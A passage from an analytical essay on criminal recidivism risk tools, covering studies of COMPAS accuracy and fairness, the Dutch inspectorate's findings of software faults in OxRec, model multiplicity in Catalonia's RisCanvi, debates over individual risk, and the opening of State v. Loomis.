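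The experiment also made the task unusually easy. Participants saw only a few facts, nearly all of them useful, and learned after each answer whether they were right, whereas judges read long files and may never learn what happened to the people they released. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with 645 participants and varied these conditions. Under the original conditions, the result was nearly the same as before, with accuracy of 64% for people and 65% for COMPAS.

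The results changed when participants predicted arrests for violence, which only 11% of the defendants went on to have. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, the same score it would have got by predicting no violence for anyone. People were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, because they expected far too much violence even though the instructions repeatedly gave them the base rate.

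A better test of the tools was whether they could pick out the riskiest people. Lin and colleagues gave participants ten more facts about each person, including some about work and drug use, and no feedback on their predictions. In one state, 9% of the people in the data returned to prison. The half whom participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who returned, compared with the 50% expected from choosing half at random. The half whom the LSI-R, another common tool, rated riskiest included 74%.

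So Dressel and Farid's result doesn't show that people generally predict as well as formulas. Both experiments also used participants who weren't judges, who have training and see the defendant in person. Dressel and Farid's finding about the two-variable formula is more damaging to COMPAS, and Lin and colleagues' results don't undermine it. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of newer models, likewise finds that simple statistical methods predict reoffending about as well as complex ones. If age and criminal record contain most of the usable information, a long questionnaire adds little accuracy and gives officials more chances to enter something incorrectly.

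### An attempt to reconstruct the formula

Rudin and colleagues tried to work out from the Broward County scores how COMPAS used this information. They looked for people with no criminal history whose current arrest was their first. According to the documentation, these people should have the lowest possible raw score for their age. If the formula subtracted a fixed amount for each year of age, their scores would fall on a straight line when plotted against age.

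The raw score for general reoffending fell with age along a curve. Each extra year lowered it by about 0.056 up to the age of 33, by 0.032 between 33 and 50, and by 0.021 after that. Either the documentation was wrong or it left out a step. The company's later response suggested it had transformed age before using it.

This matters for another of ProPublica's findings, that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score even after adjusting for age, criminal record and other factors. ProPublica's published model used three age bands, not the straight-line effect of age that Rudin and colleagues say it assumed. But bands as wide as "under 25" and "over 45" can also miss differences in age, and the Black defendants in the data tended to be younger. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimated age curve from the scores, race barely helped them predict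 what remained. They also found that a model using age alone had error rates as unequal as those of COMPAS, so the disparity could arise from a public formula that does not use race.

Their own conclusion, that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account, is still a hypothesis. They had none of the answers to the questions on education, work and drug use. After they subtracted the effect of age, criminal history explained surprisingly little of what remained of the score, and they could not tell whether this was due to the missing answers, errors in the records or something else. One man with a record of cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery had received the lowest possible score. They suspected that someone had entered his history wrongly, but only the company could check the calculation.

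### Rearrest is not reoffending

All these tests use arrests or other records as a proxy for crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015, so some of the people ProPublica counted as false positives had probably committed crimes without getting caught. Some of those it counted as reoffenders may also have been innocent.

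Such errors would mostly make the results less precise if they affected everyone equally, but they do more harm when police catch a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in another. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in the first and 40% in the second. The records will show 240 reoffenders in the first neighbourhood and 160 in the second. A tool trained on those records will rate the first neighbourhood's residents as riskier, and it will appear well calibrated when tested against the same records.

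The COMPAS scores in Broward County are therefore calibrated to arrests. Flores and colleagues concede that differences in rearrest rates reflect the behaviour of both the justice system and defendants, but they still treat the higher rate among Black defendants as a true difference in the likelihood of reoffending, which their data can't establish. ProPublica's error rates have the same weakness because they also count arrests.

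Singh and Castillo (2026) add in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that arrests haven't been scrutinized by a court, and that training on them can reinforce existing bias. The prison system in Catalonia instead counts people who return to prison under a new sentence. This excludes arrests that don't lead to a conviction, but it misses even more undetected crime and is much harder to record correctly. Many computer scientists have ignored such problems. *It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, describes how the Broward County data became a standard benchmark for fairness research, often in papers that didn't consider how criminal justice works.

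### The people nobody released

Even if police solved every crime, the records still wouldn't show what detained defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same high score, and a judge releases the 40 who seem safest. If 16 of them are arrested again, the rearrest rate for that score appears to be 40%. But the records don't show how many of the 60 detained defendants would have been arrested again. If the judge chose well, it might be 42, which would make the true rate 58%. If the judge chose badly, the true rate may be 40% or lower.

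It is difficult to show that a tool would do better than judges, because when a formula recommends releasing someone whom a judge detained, nobody can check who was right. A developer can assume that the detained person would have behaved like a released person with the same recorded facts, but the judge may have seen something that isn't in the records, such as a threat made in court.

Economists studying bail have found a partial way round this by comparing judges. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, so its judges see similar defendants. A lenient judge releases 80 of every 100 and a strict judge releases 60. Researchers can use the score to pick the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 80 and treat them as if they had been detained. That leaves 60 people, as many as the strict judge released, and there are records of what all of them did. If 14 of these 60 had a new arrest, compared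 with 18 of the strict judge's 60, the score was a better guide to whom to detain than the strict judge's own judgment.

The method works only if the assignment is close to random. It also can't show what would have happened to people whom even the lenient judge detained. It can therefore support using a score to detain more selectively than lenient judges do, but not to release people whom no judge would release. Studies that only compare scores with later arrests, including those of Broward County, lack even the protection of near-random assignment.

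### Value judgements in the design

Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that developers can't build a tool like COMPAS without making value judgements, because design involves trade-offs. Biddle draws on the philosophical idea of inductive risk, which holds that the amount of evidence we should require before accepting a claim depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong.

In the data that Flores and colleagues analysed, raising the threshold for a flag from a medium score to a high one wrongly flags 651 fewer people but misses 806 more who go on to have a new arrest. The higher threshold is better only if a wrong flag is more than about 1.24 times as bad as a miss, and more data about the defendants could not settle that.

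Choosing what a tool predicts also means deciding which harms could justify keeping someone in jail. A tool that predicts any new arrest counts a petty offence as a failure, just as it does a robbery. Predicting only violent offences leaves out burglary and provides far fewer cases to train on.

A defender of the scores can accept much of this. Flores and colleagues stress that COMPAS estimates risk in three categories and makes no yes-or-no predictions, so whoever uses the scores chooses the threshold. A legislature could set it publicly, whereas judges who rely on instinct seldom say how they weigh the two kinds of error. Biddle agrees that human decisions involve value judgements in similar ways. Flores and colleagues add that dropping the tools would leave these decisions to unaided judgement, which research has generally found less accurate, and could stall efforts to send fewer people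 to prison.

This is a good answer about the threshold, although a developer that labels some scores "high" has already influenced how judges will use them. It is less convincing about the choice of outcome. A county can move the threshold, but a score built to predict any arrest does not estimate the risk of violence, even if that is what worries the judge.

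## OxRec: years of wrong scores from a published formula

OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, is a formula for predicting reoffending that University of Oxford researchers developed in 2016. The Dutch probation service adopted it in 2018. Its weights are public, unlike those in COMPAS. In February 2026, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), revealed that the service's software had never calculated the intended predictions. The case shows that a sound formula doesn't guarantee that the software applies it correctly.

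### How the tool works

The probation service advises prosecutors, courts and prison authorities about suspects and offenders. An employee looks into matters such as a person's housing, finances and addictions, then enters 13 facts into OxRec, including age, sex, length of detention, income and drug misuse. OxRec estimates the probability that the person will reoffend within one year and within two. For reoffending of any kind, it labels a risk below 30% "low", 30% to 50% "medium" and above 50% "high". For violent reoffending, the cut-offs are 10% and 30%. In 2023 and 2024, employees used it more than 43,500 times a year.

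The researchers derived the weights from records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners, using Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. Each fact raises or lowers a sum, L. In a standard Cox model the sum then gives the risk:

risk = 1 − S^(e^L)

Here S is the share of people with a sum of zero who do not reoffend in the period, and e is about 2.718. For violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 to the sum, which multiplies the rate of reoffending by about 1.5. Being a woman subtracts 1.364, which cuts the rate to about a quarter.

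The inspectors call this machine learning and say OxRec falls under the EU's AI Act, which the service disputes. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) note in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* that researchers choose the structure of such a model in advance and the method only estimates the weights. An expert can follow the whole calculation, whether or not it is called machine learning.

### Three faults and two missing facts

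OxRec has separate formulas for prisoners and for people who are not in prison, and the software swapped them. It therefore underestimated prisoners' risk and overestimated everyone else's.

The software also treated people detained for less than six months as if they had not been in prison. That should have given them the wrong formula, but because the formulas were swapped, they got the right one. Repairing only the swap would have made their scores wrong.

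The remaining fault was in the formula for general reoffending, where the software added 0.512 to the sum for drug misuse instead of 0.571. In a standard Cox model, a drug user whose risk should be 40% would get a score of about 38%.

The inspectors found all three faults by examining the program code, its version history and the design documents. The faults had been there since 2018.

The service created a separate problem by deliberately leaving out two factors that the original formula used. It dropped migration background because using it would have violated the constitution's ban on discrimination. It also left out severe mental illness, such as psychosis, for which the researchers had no Dutch data.

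The formula still contained the weights for the dropped questions. Everyone received 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. The software also scored everyone as having no severe mental illness, and employees could not change this, so people with psychosis got scores that were too low. Using a fixed value can work for estimating a group's average risk, but it produces errors about individuals. To remove a question properly, researchers have to re-estimate all the other weights, because each depends on the rest.

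### How much the scores changed

To measure the effect, the inspectors created every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. For each one, they calculated the risk using both the intended formula and the service's version, then compared the resulting categories.

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
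| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

For general reoffending, about 21% of the combinations were in the wrong category, and most of these should have been in a higher one. Some predictions were off by more than 15 percentage points. The effect on violent reoffending was smaller because the two swapped formulas differ less there.

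The simulation counted combinations of answers, not people, although DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time" and ministers spoke of 21% of cases. Combinations with psychosis counted as much as those without, although psychosis is rare. The form offers four lengths of detention, three of them six months or more. If each carried equal weight, about three quarters of the combinations described prisoners whose scores the swap pushed down. The service also scores suspects and offenders who have not been in prison, and the swap pushed their scores up. Scores that were too high may therefore have been more common among real clients than in the table.

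The comparison also combines the effects of the programming faults and the missing facts. The intended formula in the simulation still included migration background, which the service could not lawfully have used, so some of the 21% isn't due to the software. A category counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the intended formula's, whether or not the person reoffended.

A better estimate should be possible, because the service has collected data on its clients since 2018. If it kept their answers, it could recalculate their scores with the corrected program and find out how many people had received the wrong category, and who they were.

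### A validation that did not carry over

Before introducing OxRec, the service asked the developers to test the formula on the records of 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The Dutch group had more drug use and more violent offences than the Swedish prisoners but reoffended less, and the formula greatly overestimated their risk.

The developers then recalibrated it by multiplying everyone's predicted risk by a constant. Suppose a formula predicts that 30% of a group will reoffend, but only 20% do. Multiplying every prediction by two thirds corrects the average. It doesn't change who ranks above whom, so the AUC stays the same. If drug use is a weaker sign of reoffending in the Netherlands than in Sweden, drug users' predictions will still be too high compared with everyone else's.

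Definitions also differed between the two countries for 11 of the 13 facts, which the developers thought might partly explain the weaker results. In the Swedish data, a person had work if they were paid for at least four hours a month, while the Dutch service also counted volunteering and looking after children. The service also used the tool on suspects who had not been convicted, though the weights came entirely from data on prisoners.

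This was still more validation than many tools get, but the AUC of 0.68 is for the correct formula, and the service then installed a faulty version. Nobody knows whether that version predicted reoffending much worse, because nobody compared its scores with what clients later did.

A programmer could have found the faults by inventing a few clients, working out their risks by hand from the published formula and comparing them with the program's answers. If some of the clients had been in prison and others had not, the swap would have been obvious. Comparing scores with later outcomes could also have revealed it, but only if someone had looked at prisoners separately, since scores that are too high and too low partly cancel out in an overall average. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that there were too few software tests to catch the errors, no periodic validation, and no person or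 body in charge of maintaining the tools.

The service also used three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The inspectors found no faults in how the software calculated individual scores for these tools, but the service did not know how well they worked on its clients. Unlike OxRec, two of them, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, had apparently never been validated in the Netherlands. A Dutch study of the third, STATIC-99R, found an AUC of 0.74 but did not check calibration, and its data came from 1995 to 2002.

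### Why nobody noticed

The service was fairly open about OxRec. Its reports to the courts gave the percentage and the category, and the inspectors found OxRec estimates in 97 published judgments. A defence lawyer who knew the client's answers could have recalculated the percentage from the published formula. Apparently no one did, but a lawyer who sees a risk of 34% has no reason to suspect that it should be 39%.

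Openness did lead to another kind of criticism. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that one of the 13 facts, a score for the person's neighbourhood, could stand in for ethnicity. The service replied that the tool didn't include ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed predictions by only 0 to 2% on average. The inspectors argued that this small effect made the score harder to justify. The Netherlands' human rights institute considers neighbourhood and income likely proxies for race or nationality, and accepts them only under strict conditions, including that they make the tool substantially better, which a fact with hardly any effect is unlikely to do. By 2025 the service had still not investigated whether the tool discriminated.

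Van Dijck could make his argument from the published list of facts, but someone had to run or read the program to find the swapped formulas, and publishing the formula didn't give outsiders access to the program. Even the employees who used OxRec every day could not see the weights on their screens, so they couldn't tell which facts had raised a person's score.

This is a difficulty for both accounts of justification that Durán compares. The published formula showed how OxRec was meant to work, but the transparency account also requires a reason to believe that the software worked that way, and the formula gave nobody one. Computational reliabilism does better because it covers coding and maintenance, but officials who rely on a validation study still have to ask whether it tested the program they are using. The probation officers can hardly be blamed for trusting OxRec, since they had been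 told that scientists had validated it, but the probation service should have checked that the validation applied to its own software.

### What employees did with the scores

The service describes OxRec as a "mirror" that supports employees' judgement but does not replace it. Its training material also says that employees may depart from the score if they give reasons. But an internal training podcast told them that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. That is doubtful, because even the untrained participants in Dressel and Farid's experiment were right 62% of the time.

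The podcast also suggested that an employee who thinks someone is medium-risk when OxRec says low-risk could check whether the percentage was only a point or two below "medium" and adjust their judgement accordingly. In the simulation, the average error for general reoffending was about five points, so a gap of one or two points meant very little.

Employees had to complete OxRec for every client. The software copied the result into the report and immediately asked for the employee's own final judgement. That judgement matched the score in 78% of cases. Employees may have followed the tool, or they may have reached the same view independently. An earlier study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history influenced the final judgement most. Some of the five employees the inspectors interviewed said that OxRec counted as much as their own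 assessment and could be decisive when they were in doubt. Others stressed that they could depart from it.

Employees would have had difficulty catching the faults. They often don't learn whether a client reoffends, and a score wrong by five points looks as plausible as a correct one.

The inspectors did not study how the scores had affected the service's advice, or how prosecutors and judges had used that advice. State Secretary Rutte, the junior minister responsible, told parliament that it would be impossible to find out. In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), he argued that the advice always rested on human judgement, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards. He is probably right about individual reports, which means that the human judgement that was supposed to guard against the tool's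 errors also makes it impossible to trace their effects.

A member of parliament later asked whether there were known cases of people demonstrably punished too heavily because of the algorithms. Rutte's successor, Van Bruggen, answered no (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026). That answer offers little reassurance, because the government had already said it could not trace the effects.

### The pause and the plan to bring OxRec back

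The inspectors warned the service in July 2025. It corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but did not pause OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, employees would have produced about 25,000 more scores in those seven months. Van Bruggen defended the delay in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), saying the service needed time to agree on new working methods to maintain the quality of its advice.

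During the pause, employees assess the risk themselves, with safeguards such as review by a colleague. The service wants to use OxRec again once it has made all the improvements, including a full check of the software. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid argued that the tool makes advice more efficient and consistent and can help prevent errors in reasoning. Consistency is an advantage over individual judgement, but the faulty version consistently made the same mistakes about the same kinds of people for years. The case for bringing OxRec back would be stronger with evidence that the corrected program predicts reoffending among current clients better than employees do without it.

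The service is also investigating whether the neighbourhood and income questions discriminate. Van Bruggen said it would remove them only if they led to unjustified distinctions, and acknowledged that ignoring such facts could make the estimates less realistic. Both state secretaries expected to update parliament in autumn 2026, but none appears to have been published by early December. *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, the tool's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, was last changed four days after the pause began and gives the tool's status as "in development".

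## RisCanvi: equally accurate models that disagree about a person

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. Another formula might be just as accurate overall but give a particular prisoner a different answer. This problem would remain even if the software worked perfectly, unlike the problem with OxRec, which gave wrong scores because its software departed from the intended formula.

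RisCanvi uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. Of the 43 facts it uses about a prisoner, 20 are fixed, such as age at first offence, and 23 can change, such as education and drug use. Thresholds then sort prisoners into low, medium and high risk. Prison social workers, psychologists and lawyers use the result in their evaluations, which judges consider when deciding on parole or changes to the conditions of a sentence. Singh and Castillo cite reports that staff had lowered some high scores and given reasons, but that prosecutors still quoted the original scores to oppose release.

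### Who counts as a reoffender

RisCanvi predicts whether someone will return to prison under a new sentence within five years. The records can be misleading because courts are slow. A person may serve one sentence and later go back to prison for a crime committed before it, which does not count as reoffending. Officials apply the legal rules for deciding which returns count by hand and at irregular intervals, so RisCanvi often lacks recent training data.

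Singh and Castillo turned these rules into a program. Researchers at the Catalan justice department checked random samples of its labels and explained the mistakes. Singh and Castillo revised the program until its labels fully matched the researchers', and also checked it against existing labels for releases from 2010 to 2015. The program gave them outcomes for 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, about 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's current training data.

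They tested their models on the 1,881 people released in 2019, whose five-year follow-up ended in 2024. They trained them on everyone released from 2010 to 2014, plus the people released from 2015 to 2018 who had reoffended before 2019. They left out everyone else released in those four years because a developer working in 2019 could not have known whether those people would stay out of prison for five years.

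Testing on later releases is closer to real use than testing on a random sample. But the selection made reoffenders about 55% of the training data, compared with 29% of the test group, and models trained on such data tend to flag too many people. Singh and Castillo also tried training only on the complete years, but this lowered accuracy.

### How 71.5% accuracy can mislead

RisCanvi was right about 71.5% of the people in the test group. But 71% of them did not reoffend, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right almost as often. RisCanvi missed 84.3% of those who did reoffend, or roughly 460 of 550 people.

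Singh and Castillo trained two alternatives to RisCanvi. CatBoost, which an outside audit had recommended as a replacement, combines many decision trees into a model too complex for a person to follow. SLIM produces a formula that adds up whole-number points. In both models, a sign of higher risk can never lower the score, and progress in prison can never raise it.

| | RisCanvi | CatBoost | SLIM |
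|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 46.6% | 43.0% |
| False negative rate | 84.3% | 12.1% | 17.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55.3% | 70.7% | 70.0% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders a tool flags and the share of other people it clears. A tool that flags nobody scores 50%. Both new models score much higher than RisCanvi on this measure, although their ordinary accuracy is lower than that of a tool that flags nobody.

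Some of this gap may come from the choice of threshold. RisCanvi flagged few people, and a lower threshold would have caught more reoffenders. The AUC would avoid this problem, but Singh and Castillo do not report it. The comparison between CatBoost and SLIM is more convincing, because both flag people at similar rates. CatBoost's advantage in balanced accuracy was less than one percentage point, which is little reason to give up SLIM's formula, which people can check by hand.

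### How equally accurate models can disagree

Developers usually install one model, but the data may support many others equally well. This is model multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, give an example with 100 cases and two yes-or-no facts. Suppose the cases are people, and a "yes" means that the model predicts reoffending:

| Facts that apply | People | Reoffended? | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
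|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Second only | 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| First only | 25 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | 25 | No | Yes | No | No | No |

A formula that adds points for each fact and applies a threshold cannot single out the people to whom exactly one fact applies. It can classify at most 75 of the 100 people correctly. All four models do this, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer any of them. Yet any two of them disagree about 50 people, and every person gets a "yes" from at least one model and a "no" from another.

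With real data, researchers usually count models slightly less accurate than the best one in training as competing models, since one of them may do better in use. Marx and colleagues measure disagreement among competing models in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer switched to a single competing model.

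Singh and Castillo searched for formulas whose error was within one percentage point of SLIM's in training and whose error rates differed little between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Starting from ten different SLIM formulas, they collected 78 models. For each person in the test group, they then calculated how often two models picked at random would agree. If K models judge someone and r of them are wrong, the share of pairs that agree is:

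agreement = 1 − r(K − r) / [K(K − 1)/2]

Agreement is 49% if the 78 models split 39 to 39, and 81% if they split 70 to 8. The average across the test group was 91%, and all 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of the people. Agreement about the rest must therefore have averaged about 70%, which corresponds to a split of 64 to 14. Most of the disagreement was about people with scores close to the threshold, where a small change in the weights can change the prediction.

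Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee this much agreement. If each of the 78 models were wrong about 35% of people and the errors were spread as evenly as possible, average agreement would be only about 54%. The actual models gave quite different weights to the same facts but mostly made mistakes about the same people.

### Why the COMPAS data showed more disagreement

Earlier studies found more disagreement in ProPublica's COMPAS data. Marx and colleagues looked for models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the best points formula's. Switching to one of these models would have changed 17% of the predictions, and 44% of people would have received a different prediction from at least one of them. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), Cooper, Lee and colleagues trained 101 models on different random samples of the data. For about half the people, two models picked at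 random agreed less than 70% of the time. For nearly a quarter, they agreed only about half the time, so the prediction depended almost entirely on which model a developer happened to train.

Singh and Castillo suggest that their models agreed more because they also had to keep a person's progress from raising their risk score and keep error rates similar across groups. This is plausible, but the studies also looked for disagreement in different ways. For each person, Marx and colleagues searched for the most accurate model that would reverse the prediction. When they instead compared 1,100 models produced by a standard method, ambiguity fell from 44% to 10% and discrepancy from 17% to 7%.

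Singh and Castillo acknowledge that they did not do such a person-by-person search, so more than 30% of the test group may have predictions that a similar model would reverse. Even the 30% they found is well above the 10% from the looser search of the COMPAS data. Cooper and colleagues used the same measure of agreement but varied the training data, which Singh and Castillo kept fixed.

Equally accurate models can also disagree more often about some groups than others. In COMPAS data on violent rearrest, Marx and colleagues found conflicting predictions for 73% of Black people and 37% of white people. Cooper and colleagues found that agreement hardly differed by race in the COMPAS data they used.

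Comparing only yes-or-no predictions can exaggerate or hide disagreement. With a threshold of 30%, models that estimate a person's risk at 29% and 31% disagree, while models that estimate it at 35% and 65% agree. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) therefore counts the people whose estimated risk would change by at least a chosen amount, and notes that the amount that matters depends on the decision.

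### What "a 30% risk" means

Suppose one model gives a prisoner a 30% risk of reoffending and another gives him 45%. Whether he reoffends after his release cannot show which estimate was right.

One way to give the number a meaning is to count what happened to similar people. In the Catalan data, 50% of people under 30 reoffended, as did 38% of men and 37% of Spanish nationals. A 27-year-old Spanish man belongs to all three groups, and each gives a different probability. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whom *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes, called this the problem of the reference class. Combining the three facts helps, but there are always more to add, such as his job, friends and drug use. Eventually the group contains only him, and there are no outcomes to count.

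*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* argues that people construct probabilities, and that the reference class problem is not really a problem. Even if that is right, a prison still has to choose which facts to use, and the choice can affect whether someone is released.

Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, denies that people have objective individual risks but thinks we can still test whoever forecasts them. Suppose it rains on every odd-numbered day and no others, and a forecaster always announces a 50% chance of rain. The forecasts are calibrated overall, but they fail if we check only the odd-numbered days. A good forecaster should be calibrated on every set of days that someone could pick out in advance using the information the forecaster has.

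Dawid shows that if two forecasters use the same information and both meet this standard, their forecasts must converge in the long run. This doesn't settle any one prisoner's risk, because changing a limited number of forecasts would not affect the long run. Forecasters with different information can also properly give different numbers. Dawid suggests trusting forecasts that have passed many such tests. A legislature could also specify which facts a tool should use, and the prisoner could then appeal if it left out something important.

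So "a 30% risk for this person" can justifiably mean, at most, that about 30% of people who match that person on the chosen facts reoffend. Even this claim requires evidence of calibration, which is often missing. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* reviews 50 studies, of which 41 reported only the AUC. *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk* found that rates of violence among people labelled high-risk varied substantially, even for the same tool. It concludes that the evidence does not support attaching a fixed probability to a risk assessment without knowing the local base rate.

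### Can one person's risk have a margin of error?

In 2007 the psychologists Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued that such tools are nearly useless for individuals. Their calculation used the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts violent offenders into nine categories. In the fifth category, 41 of 116 people (35%) had committed another violent act. Hart and his colleagues put the 95% margin of error at 27% to 44% for the group and 3% to 91% for an individual in it. *Authors' reply* (Hart, Michie and Cooke, 2007) stressed that courts and clinicians use tools built from groups to make life-and-death decisions about individuals. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) sets out the calculation and rejects it.

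The individual range comes from the usual formula for a group's margin of error, with the number of people changed from 116 to 1. Imrey and Dawid object that this describes a sample of one person, of whom 35% reoffended, which is impossible. Reducing the sample size also makes the estimate of the group's rate less precise, but doesn't turn it into an estimate of an individual's risk.

That objection invalidates the calculation but doesn't supply a better margin of error for an individual. Imrey and Dawid show why by comparing two imaginary populations. In one, everyone has a 60% chance of reoffending. In the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. If we pick two people at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 36%, that only one does is 48%, and that neither does is 16%. With only one outcome recorded per person, we therefore cannot tell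 the populations apart. We could if we observed each person repeatedly, as we can with migraines, but nobody can release the same person repeatedly under the same conditions.

Hart and his colleagues were therefore right that a score doesn't pin down an individual's risk, but neither does any other method, including a psychologist's judgement. A letter defending the tools, also titled *Authors' reply*, claims that they are more valid than any alternative and that refusing to use them would lead to worse decisions. Imrey and Dawid are more cautious. They say only evidence can settle whether the tools or clinicians do better, and note that evaluations of the tools have had mixed results. They also accept that two tools may disagree about a person when there is no objective reason to prefer either.

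### Getting two models to agree

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) argues that people who share the same data can resolve such disagreements. From the people about whom two models substantially disagree, the method selects a large group for whom one model consistently predicts higher risks than the other. It then compares each model's average prediction for the group with the share who reoffended. The two averages differ, so at least one must be wrong, and correcting that model for the group makes it more accurate overall. Repeating these steps produces two models that agree about almost everyone.

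Models A and B in the earlier table disagree about the 50 people to whom the first fact applies. If we read "yes" as a 100% risk and "no" as 0%, both are wrong by 50 percentage points, because half of these people reoffended. After correction, both models give all 50 people a 50% risk. They now agree and have smaller errors, but neither distinguishes the people with only the first fact, who all reoffended, from those with both, none of whom did. Roth and colleagues stress that their method guarantees that the models will agree, but not that they will be right.

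The method has a drawback for courts that want a simple formula. Multiplicity arises when developers restrict themselves to one type of model, and correcting the models may turn them into a different type. For example, a short points formula could gain a growing list of exceptions. The method also requires both sides to agree on the data and on the outcome being predicted, so it can't reconcile a tool that predicts arrests with one that predicts returns to prison.

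*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) notes that the same problem also arises when models estimate how much a treatment would help different groups. Prisons would face it if they used such models to choose rehabilitation programmes.

Even after reconciliation, the models may disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues suggest referring these cases to experts or using the prediction most favourable to the person. They argue that this is practical for an authority because there would be few such cases, perhaps 1%.

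### Giving each prisoner the lowest score

Singh and Castillo propose a similar policy for a much larger share of people. They would give each prisoner the lowest of their scores from the 78 models, so the system would flag only those whom every model flags.

They argue mainly that doubt should favour the person facing punishment. Prisoners usually cannot see the formula, let alone find an equally good one that would have cleared them. In effect, the policy grants them an automatic appeal on that ground. It is also easier for a lawyer to check than an average of the 78 models, because each score still comes from one formula.

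In the test group, the policy wrongly flagged 27.8% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43.0% for SLIM. It missed 31.1% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17.0% for SLIM. The policy therefore made about 200 fewer wrong flags but missed nearly 80 more reoffenders, which is about 2.6 wrong flags avoided for each extra miss. By the lowest estimate that Chouldechova cites, a miss is 2.6 times as bad as a wrong flag, so on those estimates the policy would at best do as much good as harm. Singh and Castillo could reply that the principle of favouring the defendant doesn't depend on such a calculation.

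The policy is stricter than RisCanvi, however. In the test group, it would correctly flag about 300 more reoffenders but also wrongly flag about 300 more people. The chance that a prisoner who would not reoffend is wrongly flagged would rise from about 5% under RisCanvi to 28% under the new policy.

The result also depends on which models are in the set, because adding a model can lower someone's score but never raise it. Whoever chooses the number of models therefore controls how lenient the system is. In the four-model example, the policy would flag nobody and miss all 50 reoffenders. An authority that adopted the policy would have to fix the set of models in advance and justify the choice publicly.

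It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from using many models. The policy's balanced accuracy was 70.6%, only slightly above SLIM's 70.0%. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that the policy works partly because the training data left out many people who did not reoffend. Raising a single model's threshold might correct for this equally well. They compared their policy with averaging the models, picking one at random and using the highest score, but not with this simpler alternative. Even with a higher threshold, some prisoners could still point to an equally accurate model that predicts they won't reoffend.

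In another approach, from Cooper and colleagues, the system gives no prediction when its models disagree too much. Prison staff would have to assess those people without a score. Marx and colleagues want developers to report disagreement as routinely as they report errors. A judge who learned that 40 of 78 models had flagged a prisoner would know that the flag depended on the choice of model. If all 78 had flagged him, the judge could rule out that problem, but the models could still all be wrong, since SLIM was wrong about more than a third of the people in the test group.

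## State v. Loomis and the right to an explanation

Eric Loomis could not find out how COMPAS had produced the scores that a judge read before sentencing him, so he appealed. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges keep seeing such scores as long as they also saw a list of warnings. The case raises the question of what a person can reasonably demand when a score counts against them: the formula, proof that it works, or an explanation of their own result.

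### The sentence and the appeal

Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any involvement and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three charges, but the plea agreement let the judge take them into account. A report prepared for the sentencing included COMPAS scores, which rated Loomis high-risk on all three of the tool's scales.

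The same report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe the sentence was. The prosecutor nevertheless called them "factors in determining the appropriate sentence". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

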